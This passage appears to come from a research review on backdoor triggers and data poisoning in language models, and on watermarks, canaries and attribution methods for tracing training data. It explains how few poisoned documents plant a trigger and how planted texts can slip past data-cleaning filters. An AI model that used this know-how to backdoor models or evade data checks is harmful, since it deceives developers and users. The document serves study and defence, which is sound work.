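If two lists of ten heads share five, they contain 15 different heads and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. This was the result for French in the 8B model, while German had six shared heads and an index of 0.43. Across all model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, and the value expected by chance was less than 0.01. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so planting the triggers probably did not create these heads.

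When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the heads on both lists, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. Disabling the shared heads made almost no difference for French in the 8B and 24B models, so a head can be on both lists without being indispensable. The researchers suspect that training on so much French gave these models other ways to predict it. The case for shared machinery is therefore weaker for the French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced than for the German one.

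The two studies' findings may be compatible. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model recognizes the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest overlap for French in the 8B model among heads in layers 27 and 30. They also found that the trigger's representation forms within the first quarter of the network. A model could therefore recognize the trigger through a separate mechanism and still use its ordinary language heads to produce the French.

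### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

An attention head or a layer does many things at once, so disabling it may disrupt more than the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller units with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

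Here b is a constant, each d is a direction called a feature, and each h is the strength of the corresponding feature. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero.

The researchers searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on random pretraining text or ordinary requests for a translation into the target language. Including the translation requests helped rule out features that merely indicate French output. The researchers scored each feature by F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

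They then tested whether the features affect behaviour. For triggered prompts, they set the selected features to zero and measured how much less often the model switched language. For prompts without a trigger, they added a feature and counted how often the model switched. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

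| Trigger | Activations studied | Detection (F1) | Switches after adding a feature | Fall in switches after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

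A feature can therefore detect the trigger perfectly without any control over the switch. Only the residual stream contained features that did both. For German, removing features stopped the switch, but adding one never started it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that a single feature is not enough to produce German in a model trained on so little of it.

These autoencoders had favourable training data, with a trigger in about 1% of the examples. With a more ordinary mixture containing triggers in 0.02% of examples, the largest falls at this layer were only 38 points for French and 2 for German. Autoencoders trained without any triggers still found features that could switch plain prompts to French or German. But at layer 15 those autoencoders approximated the activations so poorly that the trigger itself mostly stopped working, so they could not show how it normally works.

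In the last layer, the features that best detected the French trigger no longer controlled whether the model produced French. Adding one produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them all raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%. These features seem to reflect an output language that has already been determined. This fits the finding by Kulumba and colleagues that the last feed-forward network converts the signal into ordinary French output.

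The three studies agree that the model detects the trigger early, carries its effect forward in the residual stream and produces the new language with machinery it also uses for ordinary text. In the smallest model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared three of their top ten heads, while Antoun and colleagues found no shared features that met their threshold. These results are compatible because heads are much larger units than features. Both studies found more sharing in the 8B model.

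This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same five researchers wrote all three papers and used the same family of models. The earlier patching results also led Antoun and colleagues to examine the last trigger token.

### How many documents a trigger needs

Gaperon shows that 25,600 examples are enough to plant a trigger, but not the minimum number needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller numbers. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered through the data 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models, with three runs for each setting.

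The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents predicted success far better than their share of the data.

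No run used a total of between 100 and 250 documents, but tracking progress during training allows a finer comparison. In the runs with 500 documents, models of different sizes learned the trigger after training on similar numbers of those documents.

The finding seems to conflict with Hubble, where Wei and colleagues found that models memorized a text less well from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the larger models trained on more text. Larger models need fewer copies to memorize something, which could have offset the dilution. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text and got similar results.

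Dose is probably part of the answer. With 256 copies, Hubble's models distinguished inserted from withheld texts almost perfectly even in the larger corpus, so dilution matters mainly at lower doses. A trigger may also be easier to retain than a passage. All 250 documents teach the same simple rule, and the trigger string hardly occurs elsewhere, so other text does little to overwrite the rule, as with Panda and colleagues' new-token canaries. Neither study planted triggers and passages in the same run, which would allow the most direct comparison.

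Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger for switching to German in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by continuing its pretraining from the halfway point. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had trained on. The model needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that learning the trigger takes a certain number of weight updates, however many examples each update includes.

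As a control, they tested a similar phrase that the model had never trained on. This phrase also caused some switches right after some of the more concentrated training. Further training on clean text soon corrected that, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. In finetuning, clean data can even strengthen a planted association. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 number lists that a model told to answer in German had written for a user named Michael. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect, but when they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael.

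The number of planted documents needed may not always stay constant as the amount of clean data grows. In Souly and colleagues' finetuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a finetuned association that seemed to depend on the planted share, because 2,000 planted examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 planted with 6,000 clean. The result would be the same if 2,000 planted examples were already enough for the full effect. Changing only the number of clean examples would separate the two explanations.

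Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on Apertus, whose pretraining data contains 50 conversations, repeated twice, meant to plant a German trigger. They could not reliably trigger the planted behaviour and suspect the dose was too low. The failure is consistent with Souly and colleagues' result for 100 documents, but the models and planted texts differ too much for a close comparison.

### Rare phrases and natural cues

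Models also learn conditional behaviour from ordinary text. For example, they continue a French text in French and respond to a translation request in the language it names. The overlap in heads suggests that Gaperon's triggers affect the output in a similar way to these natural cues, but the model may recognize them differently. In a French text, many common words each give some evidence about what comes next, whereas the trigger's evidence is all in nine tokens that almost never occur elsewhere and nearly always precede a change of language in training.

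The test prompts also make the trigger's path look simple because they end with the trigger, so the model detects it at the same position where it predicts the next word. Once the model has written a few words of French, those words make more French likely. The trigger may therefore only have to start the switch, whereas a hidden behaviour in a model organism might have to persist through a long conversation.

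Antoun and colleagues used the translation requests in the autoencoder study to exclude features that also respond to ordinary language switching. The selected features were therefore bound to look specific to the trigger, which leaves open how similar the mechanisms for triggered and ordinary switching are. Lasnier and colleagues compared the triggers with a natural cue, a whole passage of French, but such passages are much more common and more varied than a fixed phrase.

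A closer natural counterpart would be a rare phrase that precedes French in ordinary text, such as an English notice that appears before its French version in a bilingual document. Gaperon's training data is public, so researchers could count how often such notices occur. Patching activations between prompts with the notice and prompts with the Latin trigger would show whether the model processes the two alike from the start or only when it produces French.

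## Watermarks: detecting the influence of a dataset

The groups that planted triggers had trained the models themselves or had full access to them. The owner of a benchmark or news archive usually has neither advantage, because other companies collect the documents and rarely disclose what they trained on. But the owner can add a marker to the documents before publishing them and look for its effect in a finished model.

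The simplest marker is a unique string in every file. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the random identifier in each task of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks. According to *BetterBench* (2024), developers can search for such a string and leave out the files that contain it, and benchmark creators can check whether a model reproduces it. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, and *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it offers no protection against a developer who wants to train on the test.

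A model that reproduces a long random identifier must have trained on it, but not necessarily on the benchmark questions it marks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same string for its public files and an unpublished set of questions. If a model produces the string and its developers had no access to the public files, the paper treats this as a sign that the unpublished questions leaked. But the paper also prints the string, so a model could have learned it there.

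The creators also look for near matches, scored as 1 minus the share of characters that would have to change. One wrong character out of 28 gives a score of 0.96. But the first 22 characters are the benchmark's name and the word "canary" with hyphens, and a model that guessed only these would score about 0.79, so most of the evidence is in the last six characters.

A model's failure to reproduce the string is only weak evidence that it didn't train on the questions. The developer may have deleted the string and kept the questions, or the model may have trained on the string too few times to recite it. In Hubble, for example, detecting training on a passage from the model's loss took a quarter as many copies as getting the model to recite it.

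### Testing a secret seed

A data watermark uses this more sensitive signal. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, set out the test as follows:

1. The owner draws a secret seed at random. The seed determines the watermark, such as a string of random characters.
2. The owner adds the watermark to all the documents and publishes only the altered versions.
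3. Once a suspect model is available, the owner computes its average loss on the watermark.
4. The owner draws many other seeds, generates the watermark that each would have produced, and computes the model's loss on those too.
5. The p-value is the share of seeds, counting the true one, whose loss is at least as low as the true seed's.

Suppose the owner tries 999 unused seeds and the true seed has a lower loss than all of them. Then p = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 0.001. If the model never trained on the documents, nothing distinguishes the true seed from the others, so each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest loss. This holds whatever the model's size or other training data. An owner who makes accusations only at p = 0.001 will therefore wrongly accuse, on average, at most one in 1,000 models that never trained on the documents.

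Ordinary membership inference has no such guarantee, because a predictable article can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Newer articles are an imperfect comparison because they cover different events. The unused seeds are a better one because they come from the same random draw as the true seed. The guarantee requires the owner to draw the seed before publication. It also applies to each test separately, so someone who tests 1,000 models that never trained on the data should still expect about one false alarm.

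### Random strings and copyright traps

The strength of the test depends on how well the model learned the watermark and on how much the losses for unused seeds vary. In small models, Wei, Wang and Jia found that adding a random string to more documents lowered the loss on it, with little further gain beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also strengthened the test, because their loss is averaged over more tokens and so varies less between unused seeds. Quadrupling the length roughly halves this variation, which strengthens the test even if the model has learned each token no better.

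Their other watermark replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, in a random pattern for each word. Readers cannot see the change, but the model receives different tokens. When several owners used this method on separate collections, their watermarks interfered with each other. The model learned many of the altered spellings, so its loss also fell on unused seeds and the true seed stood out less. Random strings hardly interfered, because there are so many possible strings that learning a few has little effect on the rest.

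Wei, Wang and Jia checked whether the test works on a large model, using BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They looked at hashes, random-looking codes that computers calculate from files. Many hashes occur naturally on the Stack Exchange websites, which were part of BLOOM's training data. Detection became reliable at about 90 occurrences. Some hashes of 128 characters stood out by more than ten standard deviations after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. These counts are only a rough guide to dose, since some hashes occur many times in one document.

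*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested a much less favourable case. The traps are named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers once added to catch copyists. Each trap was a machine-generated sequence inserted at random points in one book, and the books were included in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing these traps from similar sequences left out of training. The model was trained on every book twice, so each trap appeared in training twice as often as the column headings indicate.

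| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even so, the traps improved on existing methods, which scored only 0.51 and 0.52 on books without traps. Those methods had reached 0.86 and 0.88 on other models.

The results probably differ from BLOOM's in large part because CroissantLLM had far less capacity for any one string. It trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, while BLOOM trained on about two. An owner who does not know which kind of model they will test cannot say in advance how many copies are enough. How easily an owner can add copies also depends on what they publish. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to 100,000 tokens, about the average length of the books in the experiment. A news site can spread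 its copies over thousands of pages and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collects such hidden text.

Less predictable traps were easier to detect. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least. Meeus and colleagues also found that passages repeated more often in The Pile tend to be more predictable, so researchers studying natural text can confuse the effect of repetition with that of predictability. Because more predictable traps were harder to detect, this would make the effect of repetition look smaller than it is, although Meeus and colleagues describe the opposite bias.

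### Fictitious facts and filters

Developers remove random strings and exact repetition when they clean their data. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, therefore used an invented fact as a watermark. They made up a dish called Heritage Pie, chose its attributes at random from lists of plausible options, and had a language model write different documents about it. In the watermark, the pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. The controls are 1,000 statements with other random combinations of attributes, such as a pie from France with turkey.

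They compared how well three kinds of watermark survived data cleaning in a sample of 10 million tokens. A filter for repeated passages removed about half the copies of a 100-token text, but missed ten-character random strings and the pie documents. A filter for near-identical documents missed all three. They then plotted short sequences of tokens by how often they occurred and how predictable they were to another model. The random strings and the repeated text were separate from ordinary data on this plot, while the pie documents overlapped with it. A filter designed to catch fictitious facts might do better, for instance by looking for names that appear on many pages of one site and nowhere else.

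Shilov and colleagues proposed their near-copies partly as another way to get past filters that remove repeated text. They argue that filters strict enough to catch such traps would also remove useful text, but concede that a motivated developer who knows about the traps could target them.

Cui and colleagues tested models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens. At every document length they tried, 256 documents about the pie were enough for significance at the 5% level, though a 5% threshold is too lenient for a serious accusation. Varied documents gave a somewhat weaker signal than exact copies, but the difference shrank with more documents.

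The advantage of using a made-up fact as a watermark is that the dataset's owner can test for it by asking the model questions. Cui and colleagues continued the pretraining of OLMo-7B with 1,000 documents about a fictitious pie, then finetuned it on trivia questions. The loss on the statement with the planted attributes was 5.4 standard deviations below average before finetuning and 4.6 after. The finetuned model named the planted attributes in 76.5% of its answers, so the owner can run a test even when a company reveals only its model's text. But the conditions favoured the watermark, because the documents made up a large share of the added data (about 0.5%) and came at the end of pretraining. A model that learns a watermark this well also tells users about the fictitious pie as if it were real.

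### Noise, order and absent secrets

Bordt and Pawelczyk added random noise, called a Gaussian watermark, to the embeddings of about 210 million tokens in their shared pretraining run. Afterwards, they computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original embeddings and checked whether it aligned with the noise. For noise the model never trained on, any alignment is a coincidence. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the watermarks more often than chance throughout training, and later insertions were easier to detect. The test requires access to the model's internals.

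Ordinary data, without planted markers, shows the same effect of order. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) compares a language model to a palimpsest, a reused manuscript on which older writing remains faintly visible. He explains how Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues used the effect to test whether one model derives from another, by correlating the order of the first model's training data with the probabilities the second model assigns to that data. Pythia's developers had found that memorized passages were spread evenly over training, but Potts suggests that their strict criterion of exact reproduction hid the effect of order.

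All the watermarks described so far test a model on something it trained on. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to answer a secret prompt of 256 random tokens with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. Using a model of their own, they computed the weight change that would teach this response. They then searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, and planted those texts in the training data.

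The test requires only the suspect model's 20 most probable tokens at each position. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen response token has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being in the top 20. If two tokens of a five-token response are in the top 20, the p-value is already about 1.7 in a million. With four secrets and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Bouaziz and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵, although the planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the data.

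Model size made a large difference. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had all the response tokens in its top 20, compared with 80% for a 360-million-parameter model and 20% for a 135-million-parameter one. Finetuning on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures. Planting the secret directly was more effective, but a developer can block the output of any text that occurs in the training data. The indirect method avoids that defence, but its planted texts are gibberish, which a filter for quality or predictability can remove.

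The secret shared no run of tokens with the planted texts, unlike the deleted passages that models could complete from near-copies. Searching the training data for a model's output can therefore miss the documents that caused it.

### Signals in generated text

A model can also influence another model that is trained on its text. The idea of tracing this influence began with images. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to images so that a classifier trained on them would carry a detectable mark. They could detect the mark with p below 10⁻⁴ when only 1% of the training images had been changed.

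*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text from a watermarked model. In the scheme it mainly used, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" for each new token. The generating model favours green tokens, so anyone with the key can recognize its text by counting them. Sander and colleagues asked whether a second model trained on this text would also favour green tokens.

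Any such preference is weak, so they had to score many tokens. Suppose the second model chooses green tokens 25.5% of the time instead of 25%. Over 10,000 tokens, p would be about 0.12, which is not statistically significant. Over 225,000 tokens, the number they scored in their main test with full access to the model, the same preference would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

They finetuned the original Llama 7B on 100,000 requests and replies written by Llama 2. With full access to the finetuned model but not to its training text, they reached p below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the data carried the watermark. With access only to the model's output, they needed about 10%. When they knew the training text, 1% was enough in both cases.

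A model can also pick up green tokens from a watermarked prompt, which causes false positives if the test doesn't correct for it. When Sander and colleagues tested models using only their output, those that had never trained on watermarked text had average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. Excluding repeated combinations of tokens raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The second model does not learn the secret rule. The green tokens for one pair of preceding tokens are unrelated to those for another, so the preference can appear only for combinations that occurred in training. A typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the rule depended on one preceding token, which makes combinations recur often, and about 0.04 when it depended on four.

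*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses this method to protect benchmarks by having a watermarked model rephrase the questions. Models scored about the same on the rephrased questions as on the originals. In this case, rules based on fewer preceding tokens weakened detection, possibly because a benchmark is short and few distinct token combinations remain once the test excludes repeats.

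### Traits and canaries without visible traces

In subliminal learning, text carries a trait that no one inserted as a watermark. For example, Alex Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model finetuned on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, though the data never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The green-token signal does not require a shared base model, since Sander and colleagues deliberately used two different ones.

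The cause of subliminal learning is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It also notes that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models finetuned through OpenAI's service, whose training procedure is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check the explanation there. If the explanation is right, subliminal learning also differs from radioactivity in how LoRA affects it, because Sander and colleagues found a weaker green-token signal with a form of LoRA than with full finetuning.

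Mitchell and colleagues suspect that something similar lets private information escape through synthetic data. Companies sometimes finetune a model on sensitive records and release only text that it generates. An auditor can search that text for planted canaries, but a canary may shift many word choices slightly without ever appearing. Mitchell and colleagues therefore finetune a second model on the synthetic text and let it accumulate these small shifts. They score each canary by

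score = log P(canary | second model) − log P(canary | original model)

and compare planted canaries with unused ones.

In their main test, they planted 3,000 canaries ten times each among the Enron emails, finetuned Gemma 3 12B on them, and used it to generate 100,000 new emails. Detection with the second model worked far better than an earlier method based on counts of adjacent tokens. The second model could also complete more of the planted canaries than of the unused ones. Detection was still considerably weaker than in a direct audit of the finetuned model, so releasing only synthetic text gave some protection.

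The published pseudocode for this audit adds the canaries to the second model's training data, which would make the result meaningless. But the paper's text describes training on synthetic emails alone, and the weaker detection fits that description. Canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, much more than a real audit would use, which limits how far the result generalizes. So does giving the second model the same base as the first, which may matter if the signal works like subliminal learning. A smaller or different second model would test whether the shared base matters, and a smaller one would also reduce the compute the audit needs.

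### Evidence of use and size of effect

A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a model trained on a dataset, but it does not measure how much the dataset changed the model. In the green-token example, scoring more tokens made an inconclusive result decisive, although the model stayed the same. The p-value also depends on how the model was trained. When Sander and colleagues finetuned models on the same fully watermarked data and scored 10,000 tokens each time, typical p-values ranged from 10⁻¹¹ with LoRA to 10⁻⁵⁸ with full finetuning at a high learning rate.

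Removing evidence of a watermark also doesn't necessarily remove the dataset's influence. When Sander and colleagues finetuned a model on watermarked replies and then again on human-written text, the second finetuning raised a typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That change doesn't measure how much the model retained of what it had learned from the replies. Similarly, a developer who strips a random string from news articles still trains on the articles.

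Research on watermarked benchmarks measured the detection of contamination separately from its effect on scores. With 1-billion-parameter models, contaminating eight of 10,000 training steps raised benchmark scores by about 10%, even when the test used a different question format from the training data. This estimate comes from comparing contaminated models with uncontaminated ones, which a benchmark's owner usually cannot do. Wei likewise separates the hypothesis test, which detects whether a model trained on the data, from the comparison of randomly chosen groups, which measures an effect.

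A publisher could make one such comparison without the developer's help by withholding a random tenth of its articles and later comparing a model's loss on the published and withheld ones. The difference would measure how much publication improved the model's predictions of the published articles, provided no copies of the withheld ones circulated. Spillover to the withheld articles would again make the effect look smaller. The comparison also would not measure what the archive contributed to the model's other abilities.

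## Testing data attribution against known sources

A watermark can show that a model trained on a collection of documents, but not which of them led to a particular answer. Data attribution tries to estimate this for individual training examples. Researchers usually define an example's influence by what would happen without it:

influence of z on q = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training with z

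Here z is a training example and q is a question together with the answer of interest. If the influence is positive, the model would predict the answer less well without the example.

Directly measuring the influence of every training example would require a separate training run for each one. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, studied a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 365 million passages, so this would have taken 365 million more pretraining runs. The results would still be noisy, because random differences between two runs can easily outweigh the effect of one passage.

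### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining:

influence of z on q ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The number of training examples is n. The gradient g(z) has one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight increases. The gradient g(q) is the same for the loss on the question q. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

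At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples should sum to zero. If z is removed, the weights shift by about H⁻¹g(z)/n before the remaining gradients sum to zero again. The shift is small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples' gradients change quickly as the weights move. Multiplying the shift by g(q) gives the change in the loss on the question.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. The loss gradient is g(z) = (1, 3) for training example z and g(q) = (2, 1) for the question q. The curvature is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, with no interaction between them. Removing z shifts the weights by 0.001 and 0.0003, so the loss on the question rises by 2 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.0003 = 0.0023. A method that ignored curvature would give 0.005.

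For a model with 4 billion weights, H would have 16 billion billion entries, so every practical method simplifies H. Some methods approximate the curvature layer by layer, while gradient similarity leaves it out and compares only the two gradients. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates.

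### Planted documents as an answer key

Planted examples offer a cheaper check than retraining. A typical test has four steps:

1. Researchers finetune a model on documents containing planted facts or triggers, mixed with other text.
2. They keep only the questions to which the model now gives the planted answer.
3. For each question, they use the attribution method to score and rank all the training documents.
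4. They count how many of the planted sources rank near the top.

Recall at k is the share of a question's planted sources that appear among the k highest-ranked documents. Suppose four planted documents state a fact and the method ranks them 2nd, 3rd, 9th and 40th. Recall at 10 is then 3/4. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked source, which here is 1/2. If the highest-ranked source for another question is 5th, the reciprocal rank for that question is 1/5, and the mean reciprocal rank for the two questions is 0.35.

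On earlier tests, word matching often beat gradient-based methods. The usual word-matching formula, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued in *DATE-LM* that word matching's advantage was an artefact of the tests, because the documents that stated a fact used much the same words as the question about it.

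They removed the advantage by corrupting facts consistently. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, and replaced one with the other in half of the relevant training examples, so that one example said caciocavallo cheese came from Canada. The trained models sometimes made the same swap when answering new questions, for instance saying that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada. The task was to find the training examples responsible. The question about Ferrero shares hardly any words with the statement about cheese. The table gives recall at 50 for Llama 3.1 8B.

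| Method | Earlier test | Corrupted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of final-layer activations | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| LESS (gradients adjusted for the optimizer) | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Word matching was no longer the best method, and comparing activations worked just as well as comparing gradients in this model. On the corrupted facts, LESS nearly always ranked a true source first (mean reciprocal rank 0.99) but missed about half of the sources.

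The new test also differs from ordinary fact tracing because no training document states where Ferrero died, and the model learned the swap from many examples. Each pair had about 62 corrupted examples on average, so if all of them count as sources, even a perfect ranking would usually have a recall at 50 below 1.

### Redundancy, lookalikes and the number of facts

Earlier tests differed in several ways at once, which made their conflicting results hard to explain. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one property at a time. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions, each with a new name and a constant output, and asked it for the output in a format that the documents about those functions never used. In a second task, the model learned invented rules for sorting objects into queues.

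The metric was recall at N, where N is the number of documents about each fact. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score about 0.02 for any N. TRAK compresses gradients before comparing them, while EK-FAC approximates the curvature layer by layer. On the function task, increasing N from 1 to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. All the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35.

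The researchers then added lookalike documents, which used the exact format of the test questions but described irrelevant functions. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's fell too. The number of facts had less effect. Word matching did well throughout because every function had a unique name. The number of distinctive words a question shares with its sources probably explains both this result and word matching's poor result on corrupted facts.

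Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to the loss. If a model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). For a token that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the alternative. The same factor may explain why models do not memorize canaries that they can copy. Here it hides the words that taught the fact, because by the end of training the model predicts them confidently. Averaging over the whole document then buries what remains of the signal under irrelevant words.

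In one setting with lookalikes and 50 documents per fact, plain comparison of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Switching to log-odds on its own raised recall to 0.35, and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document on its own raised it to 0.30. Making both changes raised it to 1.00.

The researchers also tested the remedy on an existing collection of natural facts, in case it worked only on planted functions. They removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. When TRAK used log-odds, the largest removal reduced factual accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% for the original version. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on these facts, so its benefit may depend on how concentrated the evidence is.

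### Which behaviour, and compared with what?

Attribution methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven finetuned models and found little agreement between rankings based on gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score has no definite meaning until researchers specify three things: the behaviour they measure, the change they make to the training data, and how the model then trains. They used a simple image classifier, for which they could compute the effects accurately, and compared influence rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings based on the answer's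 logit and on the loss had a τ of 0.41. Those based on a single training step and on fully readjusting the weights had a τ of 0.04. Better approximations could not make these rankings agree.

Li and colleagues planted a trigger that works only in certain contexts by finetuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. In 500 of them, a note such as "calibration protocol Kappa" appeared in a question from a "Review Set", and the answer was wrong. In another 500, a similar note appeared in a question from a "Practice Set", and the answer was right. The other 4,000 had no note. The finetuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had both the note and the "Review Set" context, and it stayed about 94% accurate on the controls.

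The task was to find the 500 poisoned examples without picking up the harmless ones that contained the same note. The researchers scored rankings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.1 for a random order here and 1 for a perfect one. The best method, TracIn, adds up gradient comparisons from several points in training. It scored 0.87 when they measured the logit of the wrong answer, 0.48 when they used the loss on the whole response, and 0.10 when they used only the explanation. The last score is unsurprising because the poisoned examples kept their original explanations. The whole-response loss, however, is a common default.

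Three other gradient methods never scored above 0.23, even when the researchers measured the relevant behaviour. TracIn's score fell to 0.31 or less when they left the trigger out of the test question or measured the correct answer instead. Comparing activations scored 0.49, but 21% of its 500 top-ranked examples were harmless ones containing the note, twice the share expected by chance.

For each method, Li and colleagues then removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table shows how much of the poisoned data was removed and how often the trigger still worked, averaged over three runs.

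| Examples removed | Share of poison removed | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 81% |
| TRAK, answer margin | 20% | 80% |
| Activation similarity | 49% | 57% |
| TracIn, whole-response loss | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5% |
| All poisoned examples | 100% | 5% |

The answer margin is the measured answer's lead over its closest competitor. Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed in any of these runs. The two results near the middle had standard deviations of 41 and 35 percentage points across runs, so the trigger probably still worked in some runs but not in others.

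### When the source is not the cause

The removal results show a weakness in treating planted sources as the correct answers when testing attribution methods. The poisoned examples together taught the model the trigger, but removing a fifth of them had no clear effect, so removing just one would almost certainly make no measurable difference. A method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing each example could therefore give every source a score near zero and fail the recall test.

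Suppose that a model learns a fact whenever at least ten documents state it, and 50 do. Removing any one document would leave 49, so each has zero influence, even though the 50 together are the only cause of the answer. Averaging a document's effect over many random subsets of the data would give it some credit, since in some subsets it would be the tenth document stating the fact, but this takes many training runs. Some of the decline that Yu and colleagues found with more documents per fact could therefore reflect a real fall in each document's influence. Their remedy recovered most of the sources on the function task, which shows that the gradients still contained information identifying the sources, but not that any one document mattered.

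The retraining tests in *DATE-LM* measure whether the examples an attribution method selects affect the model's answers, not whether they state the relevant fact. On the earlier test with Llama 3.1 8B, LESS found almost none of the documents stating the facts, while word matching found most of them. But when the researchers removed each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained the model, it answered 29% of the questions correctly without the examples LESS chose and 39% without those word matching chose. LESS had apparently picked examples that mattered more, even though few of them stated the fact.

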